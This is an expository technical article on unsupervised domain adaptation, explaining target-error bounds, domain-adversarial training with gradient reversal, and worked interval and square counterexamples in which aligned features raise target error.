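# When Domain-Invariant Representations Increase Target Error

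## Unsupervised domain adaptation and the case for aligned features

Domain adaptation is the problem of training a model on one distribution of data so that it works on another. In the unsupervised version, the designer has labelled examples from a *source domain* but only unlabelled inputs from the *target domain*, where the model will be used. A popular approach trains the model's internal features until the two domains look statistically alike. The expectation is that a classifier that does well on the source features will then do well on the target features too. Such features are called *aligned* or *domain-invariant*. Since 2019, proofs and constructed examples have shown that alignment can also raise the error on the target. There are good reasons to expect the opposite, backed by a theorem, and these results are hard to appreciate without them.

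Spam filtering, an example from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), illustrates unsupervised domain adaptation. A company trains a filter on mail that its current users have sorted into spam and not spam, then installs it for a new user. The current users' mail is the source domain and the new user's mail is the target domain. The company can gather plenty of the new user's mail, but none of it is labeled.

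Let X be an email and Y its label. A feature map g turns X into a representation Z = g(X), in practice the activations of some layer in a neural network, and a classifier h turns Z into a predicted label. Both domains use the same g and h. The source error ε_S is the share of source emails that the filter misclassifies, the target error ε_T is the share of the new user's emails that it misclassifies, and the joint error is their sum. The representation is aligned when its distribution is the same in both domains, P_S(Z) = P_T(Z).

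### How two domains can differ

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels given the input does not. For example, the new user gets far more mail about conferences, but whether a particular email is spam doesn't depend on who receives it. Under *label shift*, the class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. For example, the new user's address has leaked, so 80% of their mail is spam instead of 20%, but it is the same kind of spam. Under *conditional shift*, the distribution of inputs or features within a class changes, as when spammers switch from pharmacy advertisements to fake invoices.

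Label shift generally rules out covariate shift, except where the input determines the label with certainty. Suppose the word "invoice" appears in 20% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail for every user. If half of a user's mail is spam, an email with that word is spam two times in three. If only one message in ten is spam, the probability drops to about 18%. The best prediction for an email with that word therefore changes from spam to legitimate, even though the word is equally common within each class for both users.

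Unlabelled target data cannot show which kind of shift has occurred. A surge of emails containing "invoice" could mean more business mail, more of the old spam, or a new kind of spam. Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, says the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking whether its assumption about what stays fixed is plausible.

### A bound on the target error

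A theory of adaptation needs a distance between distributions. The standard one is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that don't overlap. If 30% of the current users' emails mention a meeting and 75% of the new user's emails do, the total variation distance is at least 0.45.

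Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound with this distance (their version carries a factor of 2) and then gave two reasons for replacing it. Nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It is also too strict, because it counts every event, including events on which no classifier under consideration could go wrong. Their substitute looks only at places where two classifiers from the allowed class H disagree:

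d(S,T) = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of | P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′) |

Half of d never exceeds the total variation distance, and the two coincide when H contains every possible classifier. With this divergence the bound, for any classifier h in H, is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + λ*

where λ* is the *best joint error*, the smallest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single classifier in H reaches. In words: target error is at most source error, plus a measure of how far apart the domains are, plus the price of making one classifier serve both.

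The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier that attains the best joint error.

1. If h is wrong on a target email, then either h* is wrong on it too or h and h* disagree, so ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*).
2. By the definition of d, the two classifiers disagree on the target at most ½ d more often than on the source.
3. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so P_S(h ≠ h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

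Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of h* combining into λ*.

Suppose a filter misclassifies 3% of source mail and ½ d = 0.05. If the best single filter in the class misclassifies 1% of mail in each domain, then λ* = 0.02 and the target error is at most 10%. If the best single filter misclassifies 30% in each domain, λ* is 0.6 and the bound is 68%, which is uninformative because a coin toss has an error of 50%.

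The company can estimate the source error directly, since it has the source labels. It can estimate the divergence too, without knowing whether any of the new user's mail is spam. Ben-David and colleagues' recipe is to tag every source email 0 and every target email 1, and then train a classifier to predict the tag. If the best such classifier has error e on equal numbers from each domain, the divergence is 2(1 − 2e). An error of 50% gives 0, and an error of zero gives the maximum, 2. (For the divergence above, the classifier has to come from a class rich enough to express the disagreements between members of H.)

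Finding the best domain classifier exactly is computationally intractable even when H contains only linear classifiers, so in practice people use an ordinary trained one. A mediocre classifier underestimates the distance between the domains, so with this substitution the formula no longer guarantees anything about the target error.

There is no way to estimate λ* without target labels, because one of its two terms is an error on target data. Zhao's monograph gives a short argument that a cleverer method does not help. Suppose the new user receives a kind of newsletter that no current user has received. One possible new user wants these newsletters and another regards them as spam. The labelled source mail and the unlabelled target mail are the same in both cases, so any procedure produces the same filter for both people, and that filter is wrong about the newsletters for at least one of them.

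Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues knew they were assuming that this problem would not arise when they published an earlier form of the bound in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006). They noted that one can construct a labelling rule that fits the class H perfectly on the source but is far from it on the target. They did not expect such cases in realistic problems with a sufficiently rich H, because the true rule would be similarly simple in both domains.

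### From the bound to a training method

The 2006 bound applies to a fixed feature map g, with every term measured on its output space Z. If λ* is small and stays small, a good representation makes both the source error and the divergence low, so candidate representations can be compared on those two numbers. The paper's test case was part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The labelled source was 100 sentences of *Wall Street Journal* text and the target was biomedical abstracts. A million words of unlabelled text, half from each domain, were used to estimate the divergence. The paper compared three representations: the raw features, a random projection of them to 200 dimensions, and structural correspondence learning, a method that describes rare features by how often they occur alongside features common to both domains.

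| Representation | Training loss on source | Estimated divergence (0 to 2) | Tagging error on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The raw features fit the source almost perfectly but make the domains very easy to separate. Structural correspondence learning fits the source slightly less well, but it removes most of the divergence and has the lowest target error. The random projection removes nearly as much divergence but more than doubles the target error of the raw features, because it scrambles the information the tagger needs along with the information that separates newspapers from medicine. Ben-David and colleagues write in their discussion that the random projection beats the raw features, but their figures show the reverse. They close by proposing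 to learn a representation that directly minimises the measurable terms of the bound, instead of choosing one by hand.

The *domain-adversarial neural network*, or DANN, is the best-known method for carrying out that proposal. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) builds it from three networks. An encoder serves as g and a label classifier serves as h. A domain classifier predicts from the same features whether the input came from the source or the target, which provides a running estimate of the divergence. Training repeats the following steps.

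1. Draw a batch, half of it labelled source examples and half unlabelled target examples, and pass all of it through the encoder.
2. Compute the label loss, on the source half only.
3. Compute the domain loss, on the whole batch.
4. Update the label classifier to lower the label loss, and the domain classifier to lower the domain loss.
5. Update the encoder to lower the label loss and to *raise* the domain loss.

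The last step needs one unusual component, the *gradient reversal layer*, which sits between the encoder and the domain classifier. On the forward pass it leaves the features unchanged. On the backward pass it flips the sign of the gradient, so the signal that would have taught the encoder to separate the domains teaches it to mix them. Everything else is ordinary backpropagation, which goes some way to explaining the method's popularity. The whole procedure looks for a saddle point of

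E = (label loss on source) − α · (domain loss on source + domain loss on target)

with the encoder and label classifier minimising E and the domain classifier maximising it. The weight α sets how much source accuracy the encoder may trade for alignment. (Ganin and colleagues call it λ; it has nothing to do with λ*.) They raised it from 0 towards 1 along a fixed curve, reaching about 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 by the halfway point, because the domain classifier's signal is mostly noise at the start. At the end the domain classifier goes in the bin, and the encoder and label classifier run on target data as they are.

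In principle α should depend on the problem, but choosing it by target accuracy requires the missing target labels. For their smaller experiments, Ganin and colleagues instead labelled the target data with the trained model, used those labels to train a second model to adapt from target to source, and scored that model on labelled source examples.

Their results supported the method. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested it on the same kind of digits blended into patches of colour photographs. Accuracy was 52% with source-only training and 77% with DANN, against 96% for a network trained on labelled target images. With photographs of house numbers as the source and handwritten digits as the target, DANN raised accuracy from 55% to 74%. The gains elsewhere were smaller. Across twelve pairings of Amazon review categories, DANN beat the same network without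 alignment by at most 2.2 percentage points and did worse in two. From handwritten digits to house numbers, it did not improve on the baseline of about 25%.

### Current use, and what alignment leaves open

DANN is still in regular use. Bolhassani, Furtado and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adversarial Adaptation from MURA to In-House Radiographs*, trained an elbow-fracture classifier on a large public collection of X-rays and adapted it to one hospital's own images. Accuracy on the hospital's images was 59.3% with source-only training, 65.5% with the two datasets pooled without alignment, and 80.7% with DANN. The test set had only 80 cases, and the method was not fully unsupervised, since it used labelled hospital images to decide when to stop training. Alignment helped even though the domains differed in their class mix, with about 38% of the public training cases abnormal, against 51% of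 the hospital's.

In *Isotropic diffuse gamma-ray flux limits from Carpet-3 experiment data using neural networks*, Dzhappuev, Dzaparova and colleagues (2026) search for gamma rays among the particle showers that cosmic rays set off in the atmosphere. Their labelled data are simulations, and their unlabelled data are real showers from a detector array in Russia. Gradient reversal reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's output distributions on simulated and measured showers about fifteenfold. This case is harder to judge because nobody knows which of the measured showers a gamma ray started, so target accuracy can't be measured. The researchers instead apply the false-positive rate from simulation to the real detector because the two output distributions now agree. Their flux limits therefore depend on inferring accuracy from alignment.

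Kharuk (2026), in *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics*, states the assumptions behind such an inference. The domains must differ only in features that carry no information about the label, such as the coloured backgrounds behind the digits. The labels must also have the same distribution in both domains, because the domain classifier responds to any difference in P(Z), which depends on label frequencies as well as on what the inputs look like.

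*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example showing that alignment alone does not guarantee an accurate classifier. Suppose g maps every input to the same constant c. The two domains then match exactly under any distance, and no domain classifier can do better than chance. But the label classifier must also give every email the same answer. If half of the new user's mail is spam, the filter is wrong half the time, however easy the original emails were to sort. The random projection in the tagging experiment had the same problem to a lesser degree.

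DANN avoids this problem because constant features would also ruin the label loss on the source, so the constant map is a counterexample to alignment alone but not to DANN. Zhao and colleagues then asked whether aligned features *together with* a small source error are enough to ensure a small target error. The bound does not ensure this. Aligned features and a small source error bring two of its three terms close to zero, but the third, λ*, is only assumed to be small. Ben-David and colleagues defined λ* over classifiers that act on the representation, so it depends on g and can grow while training shrinks the other two.

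## Two intervals mapped onto each other: perfect alignment with a joint error of one

A map that aligns two domains perfectly can raise the joint error λ* from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues proved this with an example on the number line that can be checked by hand.

Source inputs are uniform on the interval from −1 to 0, and their label is 1 above −1/2 and 0 below. Target inputs are uniform on the interval from 1 to 2, and their label is 1 below 3/2 and 0 above. The rule that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 everywhere else is correct on every point in both domains, so λ* = 0 for any class that contains it.

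The two intervals don't overlap, so a domain classifier can separate them without error. Let g add 1 to x if x is at most 0, and subtract 1 otherwise. This is one function of the input, as DANN requires, and it shifts every source point up by 1 and every target point down by 1. Source and target points then both land uniformly on the interval from 0 to 1, so the alignment is perfect.

The labels, however, now conflict. On the new features the source label is 1 above 1/2, while the target label is 1 below 1/2. For example, the source point −0.75 and the target point 1.25 both land on z = 0.25, but −0.75 has label 0 and 1.25 has label 1. Whatever h predicts at 0.25, it is wrong in exactly one domain, and the same holds at every other z. Both domains have density 1 on the interval, so for every classifier h on Z

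ε_S + ε_T = ∫₀¹ 1 dz = 1

A classifier that ignores its input and always answers 1 has the same joint error, half from each domain.

Because the two errors always sum to 1, lowering the source error raises the target error by the same amount. For a classifier that predicts 1 above a threshold t, both errors are 50% at t = 0. At t = 0.25 the source error is 25% and the target error is 75%. At t = 0.5 the classifier fits the source perfectly and gets every target point wrong. Without alignment, a threshold fitted to the raw source inputs would predict 1 for everything above −1/2, including the whole target interval, and would be wrong on half of that interval. Alignment therefore doubles the target error, from 50% to 100%. Label shift is not the cause, since half the points are positive in both domains, and Zhao and colleagues' theorem about differing label proportions gives a lower bound of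 only 0 here.

### A second alignment that works

Zhao and colleagues' map slides the target interval onto the source interval. Suppose that g instead flips the target interval, sending each target point x to z = 2 − x, and still adds 1 to source points. Target features are again uniform from 0 to 1, but the target point 1.25, which has label 1, now lands on 0.75, where the source label is also 1. A target point has label 1 when x < 3/2, which is equivalent to z > 1/2, the same rule as in the source. The classifier that predicts 1 when z > 1/2 therefore has no error in either domain.

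The two maps treat source points identically, so DANN's label loss is the same under both. They also give target features the same distribution, so the domain loss is the same. But the target error is 100% with one map and zero with the other. More data would not help, because the argument already uses the exact distributions.

### Where the error hides

The table gives the terms of Ben-David and colleagues' bound for classifiers that predict 1 exactly on some interval and fit the source perfectly.

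| Features | Source error | ½ d | λ* | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Target slid onto source (x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Target flipped onto source (2 − x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On raw inputs, the actual error depends on the interval's right endpoint, which the source data don't determine. The bound holds in every row. Sliding reduces the divergence to zero but increases λ* by the same amount, and unlabelled data cannot reveal this increase.

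Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, proved that feature learning can raise λ* or leave it unchanged, as flipping does, but cannot lower it. A classifier on the features, h(g(x)), is also a classifier on the inputs. Once g is fixed, the classifiers of this form are a subset of those the network could express, and the smallest joint error over a subset is never lower than the smallest over the whole set. By the same reasoning, the divergence cannot rise, because it is a maximum over pairs of classifiers.

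Johansson and colleagues also point out that covariate shift can hold for the inputs but fail for the features. The probability of a label given z is an average over all the inputs that g sends to z, weighted by how common each input is in the domain. On the raw number line, one interval rule labels both domains, so covariate shift holds. After sliding, all the source weight at z = 0.25 is on −0.75 and all the target weight is on 1.25, so the probability of label 1 is 0 in the source and 1 in the target. This can happen only when g merges different inputs. Flipping also merges pairs of points, but it does no harm because the points in each pair have the same label.

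Zhao's monograph describes a high λ* as the lack of a rule that works on both domains, more than as a failure of alignment. In the interval example, such a rule existed on the raw inputs, where λ* was 0, but alignment removed it. Knowing λ* on the raw inputs would therefore have given no warning of the problem.

### An exact formula for the target error

Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, replaced the inequality with an equation. Let p_S(z) and p_T(z) be the densities of the features in the two domains. Let r_S(z) be the classifier's error rate among source inputs whose features equal z, and r_T(z) the same for target inputs. Then

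ε_T = ε_S + density gap + error-rate gap

- density gap = ∫ (p_T(z) − p_S(z)) r_S(z) dz
- error-rate gap = ∫ p_T(z) (r_T(z) − r_S(z)) dz

To check it, write ε_S as ∫ p_S r_S and expand. Everything cancels except ∫ p_T r_T, which is ε_T.

The density gap is the extra error from target inputs falling more often on feature values where the classifier is already weak. It involves only source labels and unlabelled target inputs, and alignment sets it to zero. The error-rate gap is the difference in error between target and source inputs that have the *same* features. It depends on r_T, so measuring it requires target labels, and the training objective does not constrain it. In the interval example, r_S is 0 everywhere. After sliding, r_T is 1 everywhere and the error-rate gap is 1, whereas both are 0 after flipping.

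The density gap is at most the largest value of r_S times the total variation distance between the two feature distributions. If the classifier is accurate at every feature value, the gap is close to zero whether or not the features are aligned, so alignment can do little to reduce it. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, proved the corresponding result for cross-entropy, the loss that neural classifiers usually minimise. Their result assumes that both domains cover the same feature values. At target features where the source has no data, r_S can't be measured.

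Their exact decomposition has a similar structure. They trace earlier failure examples to the part that depends on how labels relate to features in each domain, whereas DANN acts on the other part. They apply the same analysis to a case where DANN succeeds, adapting from plain handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds. The raw inputs of those two domains don't overlap either, but DANN works because aligning the features also brings matching digits together. This explanation could not have predicted the success, because checking which digits came together requires target labels.

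### A bound in terms of the two labelling rules

Zhao and colleagues drew a different lesson from their example. They proposed a new upper bound in which the distance between the true labelling rules f_S and f_T replaces λ*:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + divergence + min( E_S|f_S − f_T| , E_T|f_S − f_T| )

The last term is how often the two labelling rules disagree, in whichever domain they disagree less. On the slid features they disagree everywhere, so the term is 1, and on the flipped features it is 0. Unlike λ*, this term does not depend on the choice of classifiers. It also makes explicit the missing condition that the labelling rules must be close, as well as the feature distributions. But it contains f_T, so, like λ*, it cannot be computed from unlabelled target data.

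Zhao and colleagues say that their bound is tighter than the older one in some cases, and they give the raw intervals as an example. The two rules, as they write them, disagree on half of each domain, so the new term is 1/2. For the class of rules that predict 0 exactly on an interval, they give λ* = 1, but the correct value is 1/2. The rule that predicts 0 on [−1, −1/2] makes no source errors and misclassifies half of the target, so its joint error is 1/2. No other rule in the class does better. An interval that misses one domain entirely gets half of that domain wrong, and an interval that reaches into both also covers everything between them, so it gets at least half of each wrong. The two bounds are therefore equal in this example.

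If the class contains both labelling rules, the older bound is never worse in this comparison. The classifier f_S has source error 0 and target error E_T|f_S − f_T|, so λ* is at most E_T|f_S − f_T|. Similarly, f_T has target error 0 and source error E_S|f_S − f_T|, so λ* is at most the smaller of the two expectations.

The new bound also fails without this condition, although Zhao and colleagues state it for any class. Suppose the only available filters are "everything is spam" and "nothing is spam". All users agree on what spam is, but it makes up 10% of the current users' mail and 90% of the new user's. For the filter "nothing is spam", the source error is 10%, the divergence is 0 and the labelling rules never disagree. The bound therefore limits the target error to 10%, but the actual error is 90%. The bound's contribution is to identify what has to stay fixed, rather than to give a smaller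 limit on the error.

### Richer encoders allow more wrong alignments

In the interval example, the right and wrong maps reach the same objective value. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka, 2020) gives an example in which the wrong map reaches a lower one. The inputs are points in a plane, the representation is a single number, and the share of positives differs slightly between the domains, say 51% in the source and 49% in the target. An encoder that keeps the classes matched leaves a small mismatch, because more source points than target points land on the positive side. An encoder that swaps the target's classes maps the target's negatives, 51% of its points, exactly onto the source's positives. The objective is then zero and the target error is 100%. A linear encoder can't perform the swap, so training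 produces the correct map despite the small mismatch.

Chuang and colleagues' bound reflects this with a term for the complexity of the encoder:

max over h, g, g′ of | P_S(h(g(x)) ≠ h(g′(x))) − P_T(h(g(x)) ≠ h(g′(x))) |

This term measures how much the predictions of two encoders that share a classifier can differ on the target while matching on the source. With a shared classifier, sliding and flipping give the same prediction on every source point and different predictions on every target point, so the term is 1. Allowing more encoders can increase the term but never decrease it.

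They tested the idea by training DANN with encoders of different depths. With a fixed classifier, the target error on Amazon reviews fell as the encoder grew from a few layers and then rose again. Adding up to six convolutional layers to a two-layer encoder eventually raised the target error by 19.8% over the best depth when adapting from plain digits to digits on coloured backgrounds. Adding up to 24 layers raised it by 8.8% when adapting from house numbers to handwritten digits. Widening the layers or deepening the classifier had less effect. Generalization on the source barely changed, so the problem would not have shown up in source accuracy. These results fit the theory, but they don't establish that mismatched classes caused the rise, because very deep networks are also harder to train adversarially.

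In *The Role of Embedding Complexity in Domain-invariant Representations* (2019), Chuang and colleagues had already advised using the simplest encoder that can still align the domains. The 2020 paper adds a way to estimate a model's target error without target labels. After training the model, one trains a second "check" model that must also fit the source and align the features, but that disagrees with the first on as many target inputs as possible. The disagreement between the two models is the estimate. Across twelve pairings of digit datasets, it was off by 4.3 percentage points on average for DANN models, compared with 24.2 points for an estimate based on the models' own confidence.

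The method assumes that the check models are accurate on the target, but in the interval example some would not be. A model that flips and a model that slides disagree everywhere, so each would get an estimate of 100% when checked against the other. That is a useful warning that the data don't determine the answer, but it doesn't identify the right model.

### What would settle the choice

Simple encoders allow fewer wrong alignments, but some remain. An encoder limited to straight-line maps can still either slide or flip the target interval. *Domain-shift adaptation via linear transformations* (2022) reports the same problem with real data. Its algorithm aligns the two domains with an orthogonal matrix, which can only rotate or reflect. When distinguishing the digit 2 from the digit 7, the algorithm found an "anti-alignment". With a small set of labelled target examples, it found the proper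 alignment, and accuracy rose by 6%.

In *Identifiability Conditions for Domain Adaptation*, Gulrajani and Hashimoto (2022) explain that wrong maps that still align the domains correspond to symmetries of the data. A uniform distribution looks the same when flipped end to end, so sliding one interval onto the other and then flipping it still aligns the domains. A lopsided distribution would not match its mirror image. Gulrajani and Hashimoto prove that if a correct one-to-one linear map between the domains exists, weak conditions on the third moments, which measure lopsidedness, are enough to identify it. This result requires the restriction to linear maps, because an encoder that can stretch as well as flip can match any continuous distribution on a line to any other in reverse order, even lopsided ones.

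Another approach is to collect more domains and assume something about how they differ. *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (2023) splits the hidden causes of the data into a part that is the same in every domain and a part that changes. It proves that a model can recover the unchanging part if the domains vary enough. Roughly, any region of the hidden space that the unchanging part alone does not define must have different probabilities in at least two domains. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) recovers the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the unlabelled target, using several source domains and assuming that a few numbers per domain describe how the domains differ. Nobody can verify that assumption for the target from unlabelled data alone, but the interval example lacks this kind of information.

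## A square with two candidate features: what a representation discards

In the interval example, the harmful encoder cut the number line in two and shifted each piece by a different amount. A simpler encoder can cause the same harm by keeping one input variable and dropping another. Johansson and colleagues give a two-dimensional example and derive from it a measure of what a representation loses.

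An input is a point (x₁, x₂) in a square where both coordinates run from −1 to 1. In both domains the label is 1 if x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise, so covariate shift holds. The source is uniform over two opposite quadrants, and the target is uniform over the other two.

| Quadrant | x₁ | x₂ | Domain | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | negative | positive | source | 1 |
| Lower right | positive | negative | source | 0 |
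| Upper right | positive | positive | target | 1 |
| Lower left | negative | negative | target | 0 |

In email, x₁ could be the length of a message and x₂ how promotional it is. Everyone agrees that highly promotional mail is spam. The current users' spam happens to be short and their legitimate mail long, while the new user's spam is long and legitimate mail short.

The encoder keeps one coordinate, z, and the classifier is a threshold on it, in either direction. Whichever coordinate the encoder keeps, z is uniform from −1 to 1 in both domains. If it keeps x₂, the rule "predict 1 when z > 0" makes no errors in either domain. If it keeps x₁, the rule "predict 1 when z < 0" makes no errors on the source, where the label is 1 exactly when x₁ is negative. But the same rule is wrong on every target point, because the target label is 1 exactly when x₁ is positive.

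Both choices therefore have zero source error and zero divergence, so DANN's objective is the same for both. Every value of x₁ has opposite labels in the two domains, so the source and target errors of any classifier on x₁ add up to 1, as they did after sliding the interval.

A domain classifier given both coordinates can separate the domains perfectly, because x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Neither coordinate alone distinguishes the domains, so dropping either one aligns them, and the objective does not favour dropping the right one. A linear classifier that uses both coordinates equally predicts 1 when x₂ > x₁, which is correct on the whole source and wrong on half of the target. Aligning the domains by dropping a coordinate changes the target error from 50% to 0% if the right one is dropped and to 100% otherwise.

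(The printed example contains slips. It gives the rule "predict 1 when z > 0" zero source error on both coordinates, but on x₁ that rule is wrong on every source point and right on every target point. It also gives two contradictory target errors for x₂, 0 and at least 1. The second belongs to x₁, and only for rules that fit the source.)

### Two worlds with the same data

A better algorithm would not help. In a second possible world, the label is 1 when x₁ is negative, so short mail is spam and the sales pitch doesn't matter. Its labels match the original world's on every source point and differ on every target point. The available data are the same in both worlds, so any method's two target errors add up to 1.

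Johansson and colleagues point out that this happens even when some perfectly aligned representation allows a classifier to label every point of both domains correctly. In the first world x₂ is such a representation, and in the second x₁ is. Methods based on invariance can't reliably find the right answer unless such a representation exists, but the square is an example where its existence is not enough.

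### Why covariate shift fails in feature space

The label depends on the input in the same way in both domains, yet it depends on x₁ in opposite ways. As in the interval example, the cause is that g merges inputs that the two domains weight differently. Written out, the probability of a label given z is

P_T(y | z) = ∫ P(y | x) p_T(x) dx ÷ ∫ p_T(x) dx

where both integrals run over the inputs x with g(x) = z. The formula for P_S(y | z) has p_S in place of p_T.

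When g keeps x₁, the inputs with z = −0.5 form a vertical line through the left half of the square. The source has weight only on the upper half of that line, where the label is 1, and the target only on the lower half, where the label is 0. So P_S(1 | z) = 1 and P_T(1 | z) = 0. When g keeps x₂, the inputs that share a value of z form a horizontal line. The source has weight on one half and the target on the other, but the label is the same along the whole line, so the two probabilities are equal.

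The same thing happens, less severely, when the domains overlap. Suppose 90% of the source falls in its original quadrants and 10% in the other two, with the shares reversed for the target. Each coordinate is still perfectly aligned. At x₁ = −0.5, the probability of label 1 is now 0.9 in the source and 0.1 in the target, although each input has the same label in both domains.

A map is *invertible* if different inputs always get different features, so that x could in principle be recovered from z. Each feature value then comes from only one input, so the weights cancel and P_T(y | z) = P_S(y | z) = P(y | x). Johansson and colleagues note that this equality holds for general pairs of domains only if g is invertible. For a particular pair and label, a map that merges inputs can still be harmless, as the feature x₂ is here.

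### Measuring the loss

Johansson and colleagues define the *excess target information loss*, η, to measure this effect. Fix a representation g and a classifier h. For each target input x, compare the classifier's expected loss when y follows the label distribution given only the features with its expected loss when y follows the distribution given the full input:

- Δ_T(x) = expected loss with y from P_T(y | g(x)) − expected loss with y from P(y | x)
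- Δ_S(x) = expected loss with y from P_S(y | g(x)) − expected loss with y from P(y | x)
- η = the average of Δ_T(x) − Δ_S(x) over target inputs

The terms with P(y | x) cancel in the subtraction. If the loss counts misclassifications, the remainder is the error-rate gap in Wu, Winston and colleagues' exact formula for the target error. If g is invertible, both label distributions given the features equal P(y | x), so Δ_T and Δ_S are zero everywhere and η = 0.

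In the bound, η is the last of three terms:

ε_T ≤ reweighted source error + coverage gap + η

The first term is the source error where the source has enough data, with each example weighted by how much more common its features are in the target. The second is a distance that counts only the target's excess over the source where the source has little data. To derive the bound, Johansson and colleagues write the target error as η plus the error the classifier would have if target features came with the *source's* label probabilities. They then split that error according to whether the source density at z is above a chosen minimum. The designer can estimate the first two terms from the available data, but not η, which depends on target labels.

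On the square, an encoder that keeps both coordinates has η = 0, but its coverage gap is 1 because the source has no data where the target lies. The bound is 100%, and the designer can see that the coverage gap is the cause. An encoder that keeps only x₁ has zero reweighted source error, no coverage gap and η = 1. The bound is again 100%, but it now comes entirely from η, which nobody can measure. An encoder that keeps only x₂ makes all three terms zero.

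η can be zero for a map that isn't invertible, provided that the discarded information matters equally for prediction in both domains. It can also be negative. The rule "predict 1 when x₁ > 0" has η = −1, because it is wrong on all of the source and right on all of the target, but training on source labels would never select it. Johansson and colleagues don't expect negative values in practice.

*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a quantity b that is closely related to η. It is the absolute difference between the source and target probabilities of label 1 given the features, averaged over target features. In the overlapping square, b is 0.8 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Unlike η, b does not depend on the classifier and is never negative, so differences in opposite directions can't cancel. The paper's bound on the target loss has a term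 proportional to b and separate terms for the finite sample, errors in the weights, and label information that the representation loses.

### What an invertible encoder cannot do

Requiring g to be invertible makes η zero, but it also prevents g from bringing the domains closer together. Every event in feature space then corresponds to exactly one event in input space, so the total variation distance between the domains is the same before and after the map. In particular, if no input occurs in both domains, no feature value does either. To reduce the distance, g has to merge inputs, and the labels of those inputs may conflict.

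An invertible encoder could still appear to align the two domains under DANN, because the domain classifier is a network of limited size. The encoder might tangle the domains so thoroughly that the classifier can't separate them, even though they still don't overlap.

Johansson and colleagues suggest a compromise based on the conjecture that, under suitable smoothness assumptions, η is larger for maps that are further from invertible. If so, it would help to train the encoder together with a decoder that tries to rebuild the input from the features, and to penalise the rebuilding error. Some adaptation methods already used this penalty, called a *reconstruction loss*, and the conjecture would justify it.

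In the square, a decoder that receives x₁ from the pooled data must predict x₂, which is uniform from −1 to 1. Its best prediction is 0, with a mean squared error of 1/3. A decoder that predicts x₁ from x₂ has the same error. The two encoders are therefore equally far from invertible, and the reconstruction loss doesn't favor either one, even though their η values are 1 and 0.

The reconstruction loss can also select the wrong encoder. If x₁ is measured in units that make it run from −10 to 10, dropping it gives a squared error of about 33, while dropping x₂ still gives 1/3. The loss then strongly favours the encoder that keeps x₁ and gets every target label wrong. Reconstruction loss is lower when the encoder keeps features that vary a lot, whether or not they are related to the label. For the same reason, it penalises an encoder for discarding the coloured backgrounds behind handwritten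 digits, even though adapting from plain digits requires discarding them.

If the features have room for both coordinates, a strong enough reconstruction loss keeps both. This prevents the worst outcome but leaves the domains separable. Some designs, such as the domain separation networks of Bousmalis and colleagues (2016), which Johansson and colleagues cite, avoid this by using two sets of features, one shared by both domains and one specific to each. They reconstruct the input from the two sets together. But the classifier uses only the shared set, so it may still lack the information it needs to predict the label. The shared features could hold x₁ and the specific ones x₂, and reconstruction would be perfect.

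Jiao and colleagues replace invertibility with a weaker requirement, *sufficiency*, which means that once the features are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. The coordinate x₂ is sufficient but not invertible. They train a representation on source labels to be sufficient, without forcing the two feature distributions to match, and then correct the remaining difference by weighting source examples. Across six synthetic and real datasets, this method had the highest mean target accuracy of the four variants they compared, which included the same representation without weights and weights without a representation.

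### The impossibility theorems

Researchers knew well before the square example that covariate shift and similar domains do not guarantee successful adaptation. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked which combinations of three assumptions guarantee that some algorithm succeeds, given labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The assumptions are that the unlabelled distributions are close, that some classifier in the class H has a small joint error, and that covariate shift holds.

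Their theorem on small divergence plus covariate shift applies to any class that is simple relative to the number of possible inputs, such as thresholds on a line. For any divergence, however small, there are a source and an unlabelled target at least that close. For every learning algorithm and any sample size, this target can be labelled so that covariate shift holds and, with probability at least one half, the algorithm's target error is at least 50%.

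The construction interleaves the two domains on 2,000 numbered points along a line. The source is uniform over the odd points, all with label 0, and the target is uniform over the even points. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and the numbers of odd and even points in any interval differ by at most one, so the divergence ½ d is 0.001. Two possible labelling rules both give 0 to the odd points, but one gives 1 to all the even points and the other gives them 0. Covariate shift holds under either rule because no point occurs in both domains, so none can have conflicting labels. As in the two worlds of the square, the algorithm's target errors under the two rules add up to 1, so its error is at least one half under one of them.

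This is consistent with the earlier upper bound on target error. λ* is 0.999 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

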